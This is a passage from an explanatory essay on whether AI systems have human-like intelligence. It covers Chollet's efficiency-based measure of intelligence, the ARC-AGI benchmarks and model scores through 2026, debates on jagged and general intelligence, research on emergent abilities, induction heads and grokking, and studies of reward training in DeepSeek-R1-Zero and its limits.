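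and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range. "Value" is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. The other terms depend on the shortest program that would solve it:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of that program that the system contains before it starts to learn.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, measured against the length of the same program. A slow learner that needs to see something ten times has to count all ten.
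- *D*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had the system's starting state and the simplest program that did perfectly in practice.

Chollet illustrated the last term with points on a line. Suppose a learner knows that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. The simplest rule discarded the exact positions of the first two points, which were needed to label the new one.

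In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill at a task with *D* = 0.6, and both start with *P* = 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 2.9, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 2.9) = 0.2. Under the formula, the first is ten times as intelligent on this task, even though both perform equally well.

By this definition, AlphaGo Zero's finished network has no intelligence, since it is only a product of learning. Any intelligence belonged to the training procedure, which needed millions of practice games to master Go.

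No method can find the shortest program for every task, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system. Chollet meant the formula as a guide for designing tests and wrote that other definitions of intelligence might be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

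### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It contains 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept private so that developers could not prepare for them. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids on average, and each pair shows a pattern before and after the same change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. They rely on knowledge that some psychologists believe people are born with, such as the basics of counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals.

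In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The strips below are an invented, simplified version, in which R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . . B . | . . . R B . |
| Example 2 | . B . . R . | . B R . . . |
| Test | R R . . . B | ? |

From the first example alone, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right", but in the second example red moves two cells to the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both. In the test, the red shape is two cells wide, which is new. A solver that treats the two cells as one object will move them together and answer ". . . R R B", while one that had learned to put one red cell beside the blue one would lose the other red cell.

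Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten colours. The solver must choose the size of the answer as well as its contents and gets three tries. An answer with even one wrong cell counts as a failed try.

### How the first two versions fell

The program that won a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, reports that scores stayed below that level until 2024. In that year's competition the best score rose to between 53 and 56 per cent, depending on the source. The main advance was test-time training, which adjusts a network's numerical settings again for each puzzle, using that puzzle's examples.

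Language models made little progress on ARC for years, although developers kept enlarging them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the competitions, traces the later improvement to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the test, the Foundation maintained that language models without this step still did poorly. If so, training larger networks on more text could make them much more skilled while barely improving the ability that ARC measures.

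ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules. People needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent. By December 2026 the best entry had reached 91.25 per cent, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the winning team. The team used open-source AI without internet access.

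The Foundation suspects that the leading models improved on both versions partly because their developers, deliberately or not, trained them on ARC or similar puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours by numbers, and the Foundation's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This shows that the model's training included ARC material, but not how much of the score came from it.

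### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to explore, guess the rules, work out the goal and then reach it.

The score depends on how few actions the player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for the level, with a limit on the credit for beating the person. If the person takes 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a system that matched the person on the first three levels and then got stuck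 would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a system can reason for as long as it likes between them.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered only those that at least two people finished. Some people can therefore finish each game without preparation, but a typical person might not finish all of them.

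At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent. People disagreed about what the scores proved, because they depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

The Foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, which let it search its past moves with code. On another game, it scored 0.0 per cent with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that the model could read the grid and use the controls, but that the harnesses contained human strategies that did not carry over to unfamiliar games. It therefore excluded such harnesses from its official scores.

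OpenAI thought the official test understated its model's ability. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and had the software compress the record when it grew too long. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official test. Some of what had looked like a failure to learn was therefore caused by losing earlier reasoning. This is a better objection than the Duke result, because neither setting contains advice about how to play.

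### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The table also includes results that Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the news site Paktechstan.

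| Model | Reported | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard figures are the best ones for comparing companies' models. They are also closer to the March test, in which a model's whole reply, and nothing else, carried over to its next turn. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain over Sol's.

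The Provider Adapter is arguably a fair basis for comparing a model with people, because the human players also remembered their earlier moves and did not have to rebuild their understanding from notes at every turn. Memory mattered more than long reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", far more than it scored at the maximum setting without the adapter.

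With the adapter and at the maximum setting, Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need more exploration than people. Brute-force programs still did. Astra instead wrote itself compact notes in an improvised algebra, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next.

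ARC Prize called this a major milestone and accepted that Astra had passed the human level in action efficiency. It did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 a game before bonuses. Chollet's formula leaves out money and computing, though his paper suggests computing efficiency as a possible addition.

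According to Faisal, the Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether systems can create new ideas. The Foundation had said before Astra that saturating the third version would not prove AGI and that it would need new tests as AI improved, which weighs against the possible criticism that it is moving the goalposts.

### The case that general intelligence is here

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models are already generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Erika Johnson describes their reasoning for the university.

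They first argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. Nor must it work like a brain or surpass people. They then assess three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, for which they could point to a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans ever achieve. The four hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that people aren't expected to do more to count as generally intelligent.

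They also answer the complaint that models confidently state falsehoods by arguing that people have false memories and biases too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence.

Chollet's argument is a serious difficulty for Chen and his colleagues. Conversation and olympiad medals are evidence of skill. General intelligence can be safely inferred from skill in people because of how people acquire skills, but Chen and his colleagues make the same inference about systems that learned from far more text than anyone could read. They can reply that they define general intelligence by breadth and depth of ability, so how a system acquired the ability is irrelevant. In that case they and Chollet are measuring different things, and both could be right. Astra's games support Chen and his colleagues better than olympiad medals do, because Astra had to learn each game while playing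 it.

### Jagged or strange

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the opposite emphasis in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Like Brooks, she describes AI systems that do very well on some problems and fail on others that look almost the same, a pattern known as "jagged intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has likewise said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

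One of Mitchell's examples is a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and a system that understood the story would have no reason to subtract the five small kiwis, because their size doesn't affect the count. Every model in the study did substantially worse when such details were added.

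A high score can also come from a shortcut. Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately but was more likely to label one malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. GPT-4 did much better on programming problems published before its training data ended than on later ones, which suggests that the data included the earlier problems or their solutions.

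These cases are good reasons to distrust scores, but they all predate Astra, and the skin study is from 2018, so they don't show that the latest models still make these mistakes. Mitchell also describes language models as passive predictors of text, in contrast to people, who actively seek information. That contrast is now too simple, because a system has to seek information to make progress in ARC-AGI-3.

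Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the uneven pattern but reject the conclusion that critics draw from it. They call the human mixture of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and a very different mixture "strange intelligence". Human abilities are uneven too. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We would also seem very limited if dolphins tested us on echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think a surprising error shows little about how intelligent a system is. High scores also show little, because IQ tests may predict other abilities in people but need not do so in machines.

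Mitchell and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree about nearly everything observable. Mitchell takes unhumanlike errors as a sign that the models' internal picture of the world, if they have one, is unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would agree, but add that the models may still be intelligent. On either view, Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance still holds.

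The Foundation's paper gives a third account, that the unevenness results from training. It argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a subject and software can check their answers exactly, as in programming, whereas human reasoning is not tied to subject knowledge in this way. If this is right, developers determine where models do well by choosing where to spend money, as the dependence argument implies. But the private games were supposed to be unfamiliar to every model, so Astra's success on them counts against this account, unless its training included many similar games.

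### Whether the description still fits

"Performance without intelligence" still describes Stockfish and KataGo under all these definitions, except that Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow a chess program a very narrow intelligence. Whether the phrase describes the strongest language models depends on the definition.

If intelligence is the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals, these models have a good deal of it, in a strange form. If general intelligence means broad ability at the level of an individual person, Chen and his colleagues have a strong case. Others tie intelligence to living minds, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. On that view, no test score would show that a model is intelligent.

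Efficient learning is the hardest standard to apply and the one that best fits Wiener's and Samuel's dispute. Chollet's formula counts only prior knowledge that is relevant to the task, so a model trained on a large part of the internet does not automatically fail. Having read about the French Revolution counts almost nothing against it when it plays a game with sliding blocks. If Astra had never seen anything like the private games, it learned them about as efficiently as people do, and the description "human performance without human intelligence" no longer fits it in small, closed worlds. If OpenAI had trained it on thousands of close imitations, much of its skill came from that training instead. The Foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes the second explanation less likely, but its suspicions about the earlier versions are a reason not to rule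 it out. Under either explanation, we still don't know how efficiently Astra would learn a trade, where the rules change and there is no score.

The first explanation would weaken both of the main arguments. According to the dependence argument, a machine's skill holds only in environments people prepared it for. Astra's instructions were to play and win, and it had to discover what winning meant in each game. According to the sudden-discovery argument, existing systems lack the core of general intelligence. A language model that learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need has at least part of what that core was supposed to provide, and it came from a large industry that had been improving such models for years.

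## 2020 to 2026: do abilities appear suddenly in training?

Researchers can now measure how suddenly an ability appears by comparing models of increasing size, testing copies of one model saved during training, or following the best available models from year to year. An ability may appear suddenly in one of these comparisons and gradually in another.

### Jumps between small and large models

The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored almost nothing on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but scores rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at 68 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have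 it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from the smaller models.

One case shows the risk of declaring limits too early. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without the changes they had suggested.

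The size at which an ability appears also depends on the method. Wei and colleagues reported that further training on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon found that this training also helped smaller models with a different design.

### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model earns credit only if it gets every step right. If mistakes are independent and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰.

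| Accuracy per step | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy per step rises by about a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the share of correct answers rises more than eightfold. A model with 50 per cent accuracy per step would solve about one problem in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems.

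In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this kind of scoring had produced many of the reported jumps. They gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they added more test problems, they found that even the smallest model answered correctly more often than chance.

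They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the claims. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods. One required the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gave full credit if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option and no credit otherwise.

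Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that scoring by exact match can hide gradual gains. They thought this could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there are no intermediate steps to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 49 to 51 per cent, its score goes from 0 to 1, but its squared error only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. When they rescored LaMDA's answers by squared error, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable threshold.

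They claimed only that the scoring produced some of the reported cases, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. A jump in completed answers can also still matter. A computer program with one wrong line may be useless, and an agent whose success rate per step rises from 95 to 99 per cent goes from finishing 60 per cent of ten-step jobs to finishing 90 per cent. Measuring the steps would give some warning of this, just as the range of early aeroplanes gave warning of a fast Atlantic crossing.

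The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone accepts a claim of emergence. The jump should remain when researchers change the scoring method, separate easy questions from hard ones, and reword the prompt, and there should be evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. Few early claims had passed all of these checks, but researchers have since found some mechanisms that form abruptly.

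### Induction heads

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and training determines which tokens each head draws from. Researchers at Anthropic found that two heads in different layers can combine to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and they call the second head an induction head.

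Suppose a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys", a name that the model splits into "D", "urs" and "leys". The model has just read "D" and "urs" again and must predict the next token.

1. A head in an earlier layer has copied into each token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries a record of "urs".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token with a record of "urs" and finds that "leys".
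3. It raises the probability that the next token is "leys".

The rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again. It works for any A and B, including random sequences the model has never seen. It can also mislead the model. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models that had acquired induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked in-context learning in 34 transformers during training. In-context learning means using earlier text to predict later text better without changing the network's parameters. They measured it as the difference between a model's average error at the 50th token and at the 500th.

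In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after the model had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. With natural logarithms, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the beginning. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models was 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. The difference then stayed about the same until training ended.

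One-layer models never made this transition, which fits the explanation because the circuit needs one head to work on the output of another. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a head could match a token by the one before it without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than before. Removing the induction heads from small, simplified transformers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

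The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models and had only about 15 saved copies of each. Some other change, such as learning to combine layers, might have caused both the heads and the improvement. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) isolated the process in a model simple enough for 19 numbers to describe its behaviour. Three of the numbers grew large and together formed an induction head. The model's error fell as they grew, and the head formed slightly faster when the researchers removed the other 16.

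This counts against the premise that a machine adopts a new way of learning only when people instruct it to. Developers trained these models only to predict the next token, but during training the models developed a general method, which nobody had programmed, for learning from whatever text they are given.

People still supplied the transformer and the text, however. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the formation of these heads depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the text and how reliably the second token follows the first. Ordinary text constantly rewards a model for detecting repetition, whereas KataGo's self-play seldom rewarded learning a general rule for when groups of stones survive.

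### Grokking

In other cases, a network suddenly begins to solve new problems long after it has learned its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, observed this in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. One table used division modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. The network was trained on half of the table and tested on the rest. Each entry was given as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that it was a number.

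The network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps it could still fill in hardly any of the missing entries correctly. By about a million steps it could fill in nearly all of them. Power and colleagues called this "grokking". It typically happened when the network had barely enough examples to find the rule. In a related task, removing another 1 per cent of the data increased the typical time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. With more data, performance on old and new examples improved together. For some harder operations, the networks only memorised the training examples.

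To find out what was changing during the long wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer performed addition modulo 113. The network had in effect placed the numbers around a circle and turned addition into rotation. To add *a* and *b*, it rotated by an angle proportional to *a*, then by one proportional to *b*. It scored each possible answer *c* with terms of the form

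cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which equal 1, their maximum, when *c* is the correct answer. The network relied on five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would leave it prone to mistakes. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If all five terms count equally, the wrong answer scores only about 1.4, and the right answer scores 5.

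Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to examine earlier stages of training. They removed the five terms from the network's output to see how much it relied on them, and in a separate test kept only those terms to see how well they worked alone.

| Passes through the training data | What the network did | Performance on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorised the examples | Poor |
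| 1,400 to 9,400 | Gradually built the rotation method | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Lost the memorised answers | Rose abruptly to nearly perfect |

For most of the wait, the network was building the general method while memorised answers spoiled its output on new problems. Its training included weight decay, which pushes parameters to stay small. The rotation method needed smaller parameters than memorising did, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers.

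The abrupt change in performance therefore had a gradual cause. But the measurements that revealed this cause depended on the five values of *k* in the finished network, so they could not have served as a warning to anyone who did not yet understand the solution. Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when such a change would occur.

AlphaZero, a self-learning system, also acquired chess knowledge in concentrated periods. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Nanda and colleagues, found that it learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000 and rediscovered much of human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

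### Chance, data and prediction

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied Pythia, a set of language models with many saved copies from each training run. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten runs of each size, started from different random numbers. One task was to continue a sequence that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. The timing varied from run to run, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

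If chance partly affects whether a model acquires an ability, a comparison of small and large models with only one training run at each size may show a jump at one size, when another set of runs would show it at a different size.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot account for the jumps within a run, because the probability that the model gave to the correct token also jumped. Baherwani and colleagues found that this probability stayed very small, then rose abruptly between two saved copies, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy after the jump and imposed them on the copy before it. The earlier copy then performed almost as well as the later one, so it had mainly lacked the right pattern of which tokens to attend to. A safety test of that earlier copy would have recorded the ability as absent, although a small change was enough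 to produce it.

Some transitions are becoming more predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a simple equation for when these heads form, based on the amount of text in each training step and the length of text the model can read at once, regardless of the model's size. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that performance on a difficult task stays at chance until the model's average prediction error falls below a certain level. This finding is useful for tasks that some model has already learned, but it doesn't reveal the level for a task that every model still fails.

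The training data and the network's design also affect the timing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that, in models with about a billion parameters, the induction circuit was complete after about 20 billion tokens of one collection of text but about 6 billion of another. Another attention pattern, in which heads focus on the beginning of the text, formed 10 to 20 times later on the first collection. This pattern appeared sharply in one network design and gradually in another, so attention patterns do not always develop abruptly.

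Research on grokking has made similar progress, mostly with small networks. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Whether and when it groks depends on its starting values, the strength of the pattern, the amount of data and any pressure to keep the parameters small. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the measured speeds of memorising and generalising to predict which sizes of network would grok. As predicted, the range of sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the arithmetic tasks used larger prime numbers.

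It is less clear whether large language models grok. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that they read most of their training text only about once, so they do not spend a long time practising on examples they already know. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) adapted the definition to allow for this and found the same kind of delay in five areas of grammar. Models first fitted the examples they had seen and could apply the rule more widely only later. This is some evidence that grokking is not confined to arithmetic puzzles, but a delay in learning grammar is very different from a sudden gain in general intelligence.

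### Progress across many tests

A sudden arrival of general intelligence should raise scores on many different tests at once. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

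Reasoning models therefore brought faster progress, and they came from a deliberate change in training. That change may explain only part of the difference in rates, since developers may also have put less effort into the older kind of model.

Even the early gains from reasoning were small compared with jumps in other technologies. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored about 136.6 points, and o1, released three months later, scored about 142.7. At 14 points a year, a gain of 6 points is about five months of progress, so o1 was roughly two months ahead of that trend. In its historical study, AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Scores on some individual tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, have risen much faster than the index.

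A smooth average can still contain many small jumps. Baherwani and colleagues trained a network to produce 16 outputs, each depending on a few particular inputs. The total error fell in visible steps because the network learned the outputs abruptly and at different times. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that language models learn very many separate skills in much the same way. If so, no single step would be large enough to see in the total.

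None of the observed jumps was a sudden gain in general intelligence. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic was limited to one narrow task, and each grokking network learned only one table. Induction heads are much more general, but they formed early, when nearly all of the models' training was still to come.

This is good evidence against a sudden leap from developers' current methods. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's version of the sudden-discovery argument, because an index of the best available models would not show the system he describes until late in its development. Induction heads are a partial precedent for his argument, since they are compact, useful for almost any text and quick to form. But they improve a model that goes on to learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas Byrnes's system would not imitate human writing.

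## 2025 to 2026: how much human data is still needed

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and Byrnes expects a general system that learns without imitating human writing. Language models still learn by imitating human writing, but since January 2025 researchers have removed two kinds of human data from the later stages of training, first worked solutions and then questions. These experiments test the dependence argument's premise that a machine's conclusions follow from the data and program that people supplied.

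### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers often teach language models to reason by training them on step-by-step solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a pretrained model questions with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers, however it reached them. They suspected that human solutions might limit a model, because people often leave out steps such as checking their work.

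DeepSeek's collection included about 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international olympiads, and tens of thousands more in programming, science and logic. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Every question came with an instruction to reason first and then answer.
2. Software marked the answers. It compared a mathematical result with the known one, or ran a computer program against a set of tests. It also gave a reward for the right layout.
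3. The software compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the others in its group of 16. It calculated an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and all have the correct layout. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is almost 4, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question.

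DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school pupils. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers took its most common answer to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives.

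Performance jumped at step 8,200 of 10,400 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at that step, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

Guo and colleagues also described an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its reasoning. They saw this as the model developing by itself. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research that found backtracking and self-checking in models before any reward training. Reward training may have made the model use a habit it had learned from human text more often.

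The model had plenty of human text to learn from, as DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this data included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many examples of reasoning, and that this enabled the model to produce plausible candidates for the reward to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

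Self-play in Go can start with random parameters because every game has a winner, even if both copies of the system play at random. A language model with random parameters would hardly ever earn a reward. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce one particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Pretraining makes right answers common enough for trial and error to work.

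### Reliability or new ability

R1-Zero's gains could mean that it had learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it now reliably solved problems it had previously solved only occasionally. To distinguish between these explanations, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and compared each trained model with its base model, the version from before the reward training.

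Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts will fail 256 times in a row with probability 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.006, so it has about a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

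A model can improve on single attempts and get worse on many. Here is an invented test with two problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every family of models they tested, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the competition problems the researchers examined, the trained model solved almost no problems that its base model could not.

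A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer had to pass every test.

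They concluded that this kind of training does not create new ways of reasoning and leaves a model limited by the abilities of its base model. Training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve. The dependence argument would predict this, because the new information came from outside the small model.

Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved an average of 23.5 per cent of them on a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a single inexpensive test of one model, training raised the model's first-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

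### Replies to Yue

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 is a misleading way to look for new ability. The paper notes that training usually gives a model only about eight attempts at a problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise the score, but it can narrow the model's range of answers and make it fail on other problems. A drop in the overall score may therefore hide some real gains.

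They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a standard set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the set, its first-attempt score on two other tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but there were more problems that only the base model solved.

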